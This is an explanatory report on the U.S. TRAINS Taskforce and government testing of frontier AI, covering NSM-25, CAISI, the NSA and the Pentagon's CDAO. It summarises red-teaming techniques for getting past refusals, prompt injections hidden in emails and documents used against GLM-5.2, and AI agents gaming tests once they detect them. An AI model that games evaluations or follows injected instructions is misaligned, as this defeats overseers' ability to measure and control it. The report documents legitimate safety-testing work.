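# The TRAINS Taskforce and the U.S. Defense Department's role in testing frontier AI

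## What is the TRAINS Taskforce, and why was it created?

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce is a group of U.S. government agencies that studies and tests advanced AI models for risks to national security and public safety. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) announced the taskforce on 20 November 2024 and became its chair. AISI, which has since changed its name twice, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Two parts of the Department of Defense were founding members. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the department's adoption of data and AI, and the National Security Agency (NSA) handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Nearly all public information about the founding comes from one press release and a presidential memorandum that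 President Trump rescinded in June 2026.

### Why a standards agency needed defense partners

The taskforce deals with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers do not know in advance everything these models can do, so they run evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's capabilities or safeguards. The simplest kind scores the model's answers to a fixed list of questions. In red-teaming, people or other programs act as adversaries. They might rephrase a request the model has refused, split it into harmless-looking parts, or invent a cover story to see whether the model complies.

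A civilian agency has trouble judging a model's answers. If a model fluently describes one step in building a nuclear weapon, a tester without weapons training cannot tell whether the step would work or whether the description goes beyond what any good library holds. The people who can tell work mostly in government weapons programs, and much of what they know is secret by law. Cyber operations present a similar problem. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page claims the agency has "deep technical expertise and extensive threat insights", and an agency like NIST has no comparable view of what foreign hackers are doing.

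AI companies had already met this obstacle. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* explains that nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that a private firm would struggle to assess the risk alone. So from April 2024, the company let the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, red-team its Claude 3 Sonnet model. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings. The partnership later produced a public product, a classifier that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from innocent ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary testing by Anthropic and its partners.

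AISI was still new when it took on this problem. The Commerce Department had created it in November 2023 to support the department's duties under President Biden's executive order on AI (Nextgov, *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work*, 2024). In May 2024, NIST listed the difficulties the institute meant to address, including a lack of standardized metrics for frontier AI, immature testing methods and weak coordination between the bodies involved. A month later, before the White House instructed AISI to focus on security, its director presented a plan for the government to build the capacity to test frontier models directly, starting with capabilities that could threaten national security (Kelly, *U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

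The AI Safety Institute had only $10 million in funding for fiscal year 2024 and existed by administrative decision, not statute, according to the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*. Borrowing laboratories and staff with security clearances from other agencies was an obvious way to stretch that budget.

In the summer of 2024, the Energy and Commerce departments signed the first written arrangement of this sort, the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024). Energy would lead both classified and unclassified evaluations for nuclear and radiological threats, and would perform chemical and biological ones. Commerce would lead unclassified evaluations across a wider range, including cyber threats and loss of control over AI systems, and would negotiate with companies for access to their models. Commerce staff could learn the results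 of Energy's classified tests only if they held the right clearances and had a need to know. No equivalent agreement between AISI and the Defense Department accompanied the taskforce's launch.

### The memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), published as the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It extended the same division of labor to the whole government. AISI became the primary point of contact with AI developers and was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before their release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", roughly the danger that a model carries out harmful actions by itself. The Energy Department kept the lead on nuclear risk. Agencies with secret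 expertise were to develop classified tests to complement AISI's work.

The main testing tasks came with deadlines, counted in days from the signing:

| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Develop rapid classified tests of how far a model could speed up offensive cyber operations | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Energy, mainly through the NNSA | Seek to develop systematic tests for nuclear and radiological risk | 120 days (21 February 2025) |
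| AISI | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release; issue guidance for developers; develop or recommend benchmarks | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| Energy | Complete first nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of the NNSA's receiving it | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| Energy, Homeland Security and AISI, consulting Defense | Draw up a roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations | 210 days (22 May 2025) |
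| AISI and Energy, separately | Send the President a first annual report on their findings | 270 days (21 July 2025) |

The NSA received the most concrete assignment of any part of the Defense Department. Its AI Security Center (since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center) presents its main work to the public as protecting AI systems from attack and theft, but the memorandum also required the center to measure whether a model could help an attacker.

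The White House gave the rest of the Defense Department much less to do in this area. It asked the department to advise on the chemical and biological roadmap, give priority to research on AI safety and security, and support biosecurity tools such as screening for dangerous DNA orders. The department's larger responsibility was to check the AI that it wanted to use itself. NSM-25 excluded AISI from that work and required agencies to do their own evaluations of systems they were considering for national security use. A Pentagon office that tests whether a model is reliable enough for military planning is therefore doing a different job from the one AISI coordinated, even if both offices run the same model.

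Two provisions gave AISI a central role in the testing effort. Every agency that conducted or funded safety tests of AI systems had to share the results with AISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. When any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the government would tell the developer through AISI.

NSM-25's testing provisions do not order the creation of a taskforce. Elsewhere in the memorandum, the White House created a standing body, the AI National Security Coordination Group, co-chaired by the chief AI officers of the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. That group dealt with the government's own use of AI, and Commerce was not among its required members. TRAINS looks more like AISI's own way of meeting its duties to coordinate than a body the White House ordered. This reading is based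 only on the public text, and the memorandum also had a classified annex.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 along with "associated guidance". The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls the old memorandum outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and for dangerous dependence on single vendors. Unlike Biden's memorandum, Trump's is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary. It instead gave the Secretary of War (the Defense Secretary's other title since September 2025), acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standardized methods for testing AI in national security. The taskforce thus lost the directive that NIST had cited as its basis, but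 NSPM-11 does not mention TRAINS and contains no explicit order to close it.

### The announcement of 20 November 2024

NIST announced the taskforce less than four weeks after Biden signed NSM-25. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported that the announcement came on the opening day of the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States hosted in San Francisco. In its release, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, NIST presented TRAINS as putting into practice the "whole-of-government approach to AI safety" that the memorandum had called for.

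With AISI in the chair, the founding members came from four departments:

- Defense, with the CDAO and the NSA
- Energy, with ten national laboratories
- Homeland Security, with its cyber defense arm, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health (NIH)

NIST expected the membership to grow, and by May 2026 it counted participants from more than ten agencies. The Department of Energy's version of the release, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), lists the laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the country's nuclear weapons design laboratories. The Energy Department had by far the largest contingent by number of institutions,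 though the list doesn't show how many people each one sent.

The release names five domains for research and testing: radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities", followed by "and more". Most of these match the risks that the White House had listed for testing in NSM-25. Conventional military capabilities were not on that list, and NIST did not explain the phrase. It could cover, for example, a model's usefulness to a foreign army in designing missiles or drones, or in planning an attack. The Defense Department has its clearest claim in this domain to expertise that no other founding member could supply.

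### The three stated tasks

NIST assigned the members to work together on developing new evaluation methods and benchmarks, conducting national security risk assessments, and running red-teaming exercises. The release does not describe how they would do this, but the instructions in NSM-25 and the NNSA's earlier work with Anthropic give a fair idea of what each task would involve.

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, scored in a fixed way, that lets testers compare a model with others or with its own earlier versions. For a biological benchmark, specialists would write problems that someone making a pathogen would have to solve, agree on the correct answers and measure how well human experts do. For a cyber benchmark, they might build a mock network and record how far the model gets in breaking into it. Benchmarks have to be updated as models improve and old questions become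 too easy, so the memorandum told the Energy Department to keep its automated nuclear evaluations current. A model that seems harmless as released may be able to do more once someone adapts it, so the memorandum also called for testing models both as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training or other changes that might bring out more of their ability.

To judge the risk from a model that answers 80% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, someone has to work out who might exploit that ability, what materials and skills they would also need, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop them. This takes intelligence about real adversaries as well as technical results, which is a good reason for agencies to do it jointly. Under NSM-25, Homeland Security was already meant to play a similar role for chemical and biological threats, by supplying threat information and helping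 interpret the results of classified tests.

Red-teaming needs the most infrastructure. Experts with security clearances have to question the model on a system where they can type secret information without exposing it, and the company has to move its model there without losing control of its intellectual property. The White House therefore instructed the Energy Department to build an interface for human red-teamers and work out the technical and legal means of transferring companies' models to secure facilities. An exercise across several agencies could also catch dangers that involve more than one specialty, such as a cyberattack on a chemical plant, though NIST has not said that the taskforce planned such an exercise.

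Jessica Baweja, a taskforce member and research psychologist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), said in a PNNL article (2024) that the taskforce let AI safety experts evaluate models "before they are deployed". The founding release mentions only testing "advanced AI models" and does not specify the stage.

### What the announcement left out

NIST named the member agencies but published very little about how the group would operate. Its release mentions no charter, voting rules or meeting schedule. The Department of Energy agreement from the same summer is more detailed. It names a coordinator for each side (Helena Fu for Energy and AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for Commerce), requires them to meet at least once a year, and runs for five years. It was still not legally binding and transferred no money.

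The taskforce's announcement gives no budget either. Each member was to "lend" its expertise, infrastructure and resources, which suggests that the agencies would cover their own costs and that the Pentagon's contribution would depend on what the CDAO and the NSA chose to provide. NIST also did not name anyone from the Defense Department. Membership was not automatically secret, though, since PNNL identified its two representatives, Baweja and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI.

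The announcement does not require the taskforce to report to Congress, the President or the public. NSM-25 did require AISI and other agencies to report to the President, but each agency was to report separately, and those reports would not necessarily have shown what the taskforce had done. The requirements lapsed when Trump rescinded the memorandum.

NIST also did not claim that the taskforce had any power over AI developers. Companies did not have to hand over their models, or delay a release if the taskforce found a problem. AISI's testing under NSM-25 was voluntary and "subject to private sector cooperation", so the taskforce could test an unreleased model only if its developer agreed, as Anthropic and OpenAI had in separate agreements with AISI that August.

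## What do the Pentagon and the NSA do in the testing?

NIST has outlined how the government tests a company's AI model but has published far less about what the CDAO and the NSA do in those tests. Most of what follows about their role is therefore inference from other testing work that the two organizations have made public.

### How a model reaches government testers

Testing starts with a voluntary agreement between the developer and AISI. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute in August 2024, three months before the taskforce was formed. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the developers.

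The arrangement continued after June 2025, when the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a partnership that began with consultations and grew to give government teams access to the company's systems at various stages of development.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says that CAISI and Microsoft would test the company's frontier models together, assess their safeguards and help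 reduce risks to national security and public safety.

Once an agreement is in place, the developer gives CAISI access to a model. NIST says that companies "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This helps because a refusal doesn't show testers what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, and many also add separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. For the comparison in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filters switched off but the trained refusals still in place, so even those tests may have understated what the models could do.

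CAISI has its own staff to run the evaluations. By autumn 2026 the unit had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams. The cyber team measures how well models find software vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them and automate hacking. A chemical and biological team builds and runs its own benchmarks, and a "frontier assessment" team works with companies on pre-release tests and briefs officials on the results.

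CAISI is small for the job of testing frontier AI. In May 2026 Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told ABC17 News that CAISI lacked the staff and computing power of the big technology companies, and that the new partnerships could bring it more resources. Experts and computers from other agencies could also help.

The last step is feedback to the developer, which NIST hopes will lead to "voluntary product improvements". By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The figure appears to cover tests both before and after release, since NIST gave it just after describing both kinds of work. NIST did not list the models, the results or any changes that companies had made.

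### The taskforce's place in the process

In the one sentence about TRAINS in its May statement, NIST says that evaluators from across government "may participate in evaluations and regularly provide feedback" through the taskforce, which CAISI convenes. Participation is thus optional, and NIST does not specify how often it happens. It is also unclear whether the feedback concerns the models, CAISI's methods or both. The wording is weaker than in the 2024 founding release, in which NIST expected the members to conduct joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

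Some press accounts gave the taskforce a bigger role. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, called TRAINS a new task force and reported that it would evaluate the models. But TRAINS was almost 18 months old by then, and CAISI signed the agreements and completed the 40 evaluations. The article also noted that TRAINS had not disclosed its benchmarks, suggesting that the taskforce ran its own tests, which NIST had not claimed. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, was closer to NIST's account, but wrote that evaluators would participate "through" the taskforce. NIST's sentence can be read that way, although "through" more naturally applies to the feedback.

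Membership in TRAINS did not guarantee access to a model either. In April 2026, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reported that the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was holding back from the public because of its hacking abilities, but that CISA, another founding member, did not. This suggests that each agency arranges its own access and some of them compare findings through TRAINS, rather than the taskforce itself receiving and testing models.

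The most detailed public account from a taskforce member comes from PNNL, an Energy Department laboratory, and describes its two representatives' jobs and what they hoped to achieve. Baweja expected to help determine whether models posed risks to the public or could assist in harmful activities. Hodas wanted to explore the strengths and weaknesses of new AI to work out which safeguards it might need. PNNL published the account five weeks after the taskforce began, so it describes plans and contains no results. No comparable account from the CDAO or the NSA is publicly known.

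### Who handles the classified tests

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns CAISSI to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, but CAISSI's May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments.

Probably CAISI negotiates access for the whole government and an agency with secure facilities runs the secret tests. Under its mandate, CAISI must coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies to develop methods and conduct evaluations. The Biden memorandum of October 2024 explicitly set up the same division of work. NIST has not said whose secure facilities the 2026 agreements cover, or whether any of the 40 evaluations took place in one.

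A test may be classified because its questions are secret or because its results are sensitive. A precise account of which attack a model made possible would help an attacker.

The Energy Department has the expertise and facilities for nuclear and radiological weapons, and Anthropic had already drawn on them. The Biden White House wanted the NSA involved in this area too, and told the department to coordinate closely with the agency in building the nuclear tests.

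On chemical and biological weapons, the memorandum ordered the Energy Department to set up a pilot project with facilities for classified tests. It also told the agencies to make sure that nobody mistook such tests for the development of offensive weapons. This is difficult because checking whether a model's recipe for a nerve agent would work looks a lot like weapons research to outsiders.

Much chemical testing can stay unclassified. In October 2026, the contractor Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it produced with a civilian agency, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

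The 2024 memorandum assigned classified cyber tests to the NSA, and a June 2026 executive order gave the agency a leading role in a separate classified benchmarking process.

### The CDAO's experience with military AI

The CDAO has published a fair amount about testing language models, nearly all of it about whether military personnel can rely on them. In its largest documented exercise, the office had the nonprofit Humane Intelligence run a crowdsourced red-teaming pilot on chatbots for military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models, according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. They looked at two uses, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that they found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities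 and biases."

That total does not measure how dangerous the models were, because a potential vulnerability might be anything from an awkward phrase to advice that could kill a patient. The method is more useful, because people who know the work often notice errors that a software engineer would miss, and the CDAO has shown that it can organize about 200 such people. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that the program was one of several meant to try out new assurance techniques and bring in people from different disciplines.

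The office has also paid for test material. According to an earlier DefenseScoop story, Scale AI was to supply a framework for measuring model performance and sets of test questions for military support tasks, such as organizing the findings of after-action reports, under a one-year contract from 2024. In December 2024, three weeks after TRAINS began, the office released a toolkit, announced in CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), to help the department's components apply its guidance on the risks of generative AI.

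All of this testing is for the department's own use, which differs from TRAINS's job, though the skills carry over to some extent. The CDAO can recruit military specialists and turn their knowledge into scored questions, and it could do the same for the taskforce's domain of "conventional military capabilities". For instance, it might find officers to judge whether a model's plan for a drone attack was any good. This is a guess about what the office could offer, since its only documented connection with TRAINS is membership.

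In May 2026, two sources told Axios that the White House was considering a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI deployed by federal, state and local governments (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*). This would have extended the kind of testing the CDAO already does, since it concerned the security of models that governments wanted to use.

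### The NSA's expertise in hacking

Evaluation was part of the remit of the NSA's AI Security Center from its founding in 2023. The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* says the center would become a focal point for best practices, "evaluation methodology and risk frameworks", and would work with industry, national laboratories, universities and the rest of the Defense Department. A year later, according to an article on the Department of War's website, the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, told a conference that the center could help protect companies' intellectual property and defend models so that people used them properly.

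Most of the center's public work has been defensive. The NSA's news page lists guidance on securing the data that AI systems use (May 2025) and on putting AI into industrial control systems (December 2025). Neither subject requires testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and the center's page on the NSA website does not mention TRAINS.

The NSA has the knowledge for such tests because it studies foreign hackers and conducts its own hacking operations. It could tell CAISI whether an attack that looks impressive on a benchmark would get past a well-defended network, or whether a model had found something professionals already knew.

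The NSA also works directly with frontier models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that the agency was using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defenses of U.S. military networks and see how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency would learn a good deal about what the model can do this way, but the reported purpose was to use the model rather than evaluate it, and there is no sign that the taskforce received the results.

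The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One points out that "access" might mean using a company's online service, running a copy of a model on government computers or receiving a model for security testing. Only some of these would let the NSA examine a model before its release.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team top models. That claim is too broad, given CAISI's evaluations and the NNSA's earlier work with Anthropic, but it is more plausible for code-breaking, the subject of his article. He reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told both the NSA and Commerce's testing center about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. He describes the companies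 dealing with both directly and does not mention TRAINS.

### A published assessment: GLM-5.2

CAISI's evaluations include one of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The model has open weights, so anyone could download and run it, and CAISI needed no agreement with Z.ai. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A month earlier, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) had raised reports of an order to stop publishing such findings.

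CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers. To check the setup, the testers first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. They then gave GLM-5.2 and several rivals the same tasks. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Benchmark | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known browser flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
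| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

All five models scored above 90% on the science questions, so their scores there hardly differ. The gaps are much wider in hacking and on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train their models on the answers.

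To combine such results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from the pattern of successes and failures. The probability that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and rises with ability. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead would solve it about 91% of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

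GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added publicly known tricks for getting around refusals, but it never refused any of ten tasks that asked for a working exploit without stating a malicious purpose. The testers also tried to hijack the model while it worked as an assistant by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 public attacks succeeded, though GLM-5.2 resisted attacks that an automated system kept refining less well than the American models did.

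The assessment lists two sources, CAISI's own evaluations and the developer's reported results, and does not mention the Defense Department, the NSA or TRAINS. The NSA might have helped without wanting credit, but the published tests didn't require secret knowledge. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, and the hacking puzzles came from an Arizona State University training platform.

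Specialist help would have mattered more in the biology tests. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI scored the responses for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so the results do not show whether following GLM-5.2's answers would have worked.

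## Did the taskforce survive the change of administration?

The TRAINS Taskforce outlasted the Biden administration. It was still active in May 2026, more than 15 months into President Trump's second term, and NIST reported that it had grown. It is less certain whether the taskforce still meets, because no later official account of its work is publicly known. The Trump administration has twice renamed the unit that chairs it, and the Pentagon has moved and renamed the CDAO.

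### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that they would no longer limit innovators.

*Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (American National Standards Institute, 2024) describes the old institute, AISI, as working on AI safety across many risks, including those to national security, public safety and individual rights. Lutnick's list of duties for CAISI leaves out individual rights and the word "safety". Lutnick directs the center to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Those were three of the four areas that Biden's memorandum,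 NSM-25, had assigned to AISI. The fourth, "system autonomy", is not on Lutnick's list, but the list is not exhaustive, so CAISI could still test for it.

Lutnick also gave CAISI the new tasks of assessing foreign AI systems, looking for backdoors in them, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

The core of the testing job stayed the same. CAISI remained the industry's main contact in government, made voluntary agreements with developers and led unclassified evaluations. Lutnick also told it to develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations in coordination with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. That closely resembles TRAINS, although the statement does not name the taskforce. The instruction became more important in June 2026, when Trump rescinded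 NSM-25, because it came from the Commerce Department and so did not lapse with the memorandum.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie published a statement, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao is right about the stated priorities, but "continuation" better describes what happened to national security testing.

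### New tasks from the AI Action Plan

The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, which recommended more than 90 policies. By NIST's count, CAISI received 17 of the resulting tasks. The one closest to the taskforce's work was to "build, maintain, and update as necessary national security-related AI evaluations".

In a presentation on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) cited this task as the policy that TRAINS served. The taskforce was therefore part of Trump's AI policy before he withdrew Biden's. Other tasks in the presentation included evaluating Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and writing guidelines to help federal agencies test AI systems themselves. NIST and CAISI were to work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on security standards for AI data centers.

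### More agencies, but no names

The claim that TRAINS has grown comes from a note that NIST added to the founding press release on 4 May 2026. NIST wrote that the taskforce "has continued to expand" under CAISI's leadership and includes participants from more than 10 agencies. It has not publicly named the additional agencies.

The March presentation makes the claim harder to interpret. It lists the current members as CAISI, Homeland Security (including CISA), Energy, the Department of War, the NSA and the NIH, which is essentially the founding list from 2024. Several agencies may have joined in the following six weeks. NIST may also have counted differently in May, for example by treating offices within a department as separate agencies or by including participants that were not formal members. The only evidence of growth is therefore one sentence from the body that runs the taskforce.

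According to the presentation, one of TRAINS's three goals was to distribute findings to "key partners" in the government's national security community for use in their own missions. The founding release had not mentioned this goal. The Pentagon and the NSA could therefore receive the taskforce's results as well as contribute expertise. NIST did not say what findings it had distributed, or to whom.

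NIST also described CAISI's national security evaluations as covering cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. It did not mention conventional military capabilities, the domain in the 2024 announcement to which the Defense Department could contribute most.

### The CDAO's changing place in the Pentagon

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under the department's research and engineering chief. The office's head had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion".

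Feinberg argued that the new arrangement would bring research, engineering and the use of AI closer together and speed up delivery. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the CDAO's predecessor, thought the armed forces would take it to mean that AI "isn't a priority". Supporters answered that it would help carry AI "from laboratory to battlefield".

The office had also been losing senior leaders and technical staff in a wave of departures that began at the start of Trump's second term, MeriTalk reported. A defense official promised that the CDAO would keep carrying out its statutory duties during the move. That promise did not necessarily protect its work for TRAINS, which depends on what each member chooses to lend.

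In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganized the department's technology offices again. He placed the CDAO, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and several other bodies under Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem*. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he liked the rationale but expected friction, because the plan made the divisions between the offices less clear.

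Cameron Stanley then led the CDAO, with Andrew Mapes as acting principal deputy. Mapes discussed the office's work in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), stressing the need for good data and for infrastructure to support more AI.

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. Most recently, on 13 November, the department announced that the CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office (SIO), according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name does not mean that the Pentagon has built or bought a new kind of AI.

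The announcement, which Soldier Systems (2026) reprinted, says that existing programs, solicitations and partnerships will continue "uninterrupted". It describes the office's job as putting AI tools in the hands of soldiers "at speed and scale". It neither adds nor removes testing duties and does not mention TRAINS.

The renaming has made it even harder for outsiders to find out who does what in the office, and so who might represent it on the taskforce. The CDAO's old website named deputies for warfighting, intelligence, enterprise systems and policy. By late November the new site named only Stanley and Mapes, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Pentagon spokespersons gave Vincent no updated account of the office's structure, and an anonymous source suggested that several senior posts were vacant.

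### AI Forge

The Pentagon's best-documented joint project with CAISI is a research program called AI Forge. The Action Plan called for DARPA to lead such a program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. AI Forge brings together universities, frontier AI companies and defense and security agencies to work on problems that matter to the military but offer companies no quick profit. University teams do the research and get access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power.

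The partners chose the problems partly through a workshop in January 2026. Eight frontier AI companies took part, along with chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*. The program covers three areas:

- interpretability, or working out why a model behaves as it does
- control, or making sure that a model carries out what its operators intend
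- adversarial robustness, or making a model withstand deliberate attempts to mislead or misuse it

Some of this research directly concerns testing. DARPA warns that today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how AI agents will perform in real use, and that a capable agent can game a test once it learns it is being tested. DARPA wants researchers to develop evaluations that change and intervene as the agent works. Another project would build secure enclosures for agents, partly to prevent leaks by agents that handle material at different levels of secrecy.

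AI Forge is mainly about whether the military can depend on AI, which is closer to the CDAO's own testing than to the taskforce's. But an evaluator checking whether a model could help attack a power grid also needs a test the model can't game. The program shows that the Pentagon and CAISI can cooperate in public on evaluation methods, though neither has published anything comparable about its work through TRAINS.

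### Trouble at CAISI

Austin Mayron was CAISI's acting director in February 2026, according to a NIST (2026) meeting agenda. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall has led the center since then.

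The center also has little money. Transformer puts its funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The UK's AI Security Institute, which does similar work, has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. This gap may affect their results. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released its Mythos and Fable models, the companies credited the British institute in their safety documents with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The comparison is imperfect because CAISI may report some findings only to the government.

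CAISI's findings also seem to have had little influence on the government's biggest decisions about frontier models. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026. CAISI appears to have tested the technology only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. According to Transformer, however, the outcome depended mainly on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

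In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, but CAISI resumed publishing assessments of Chinese models in July with its report on GLM-5.2. NIST's list of CAISI news also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. Lawmakers have also discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy, State or War. A move to the War Department would put the Pentagon in charge of the testing body it now assists. Transformer considers any such move unlikely in the near future.

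### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

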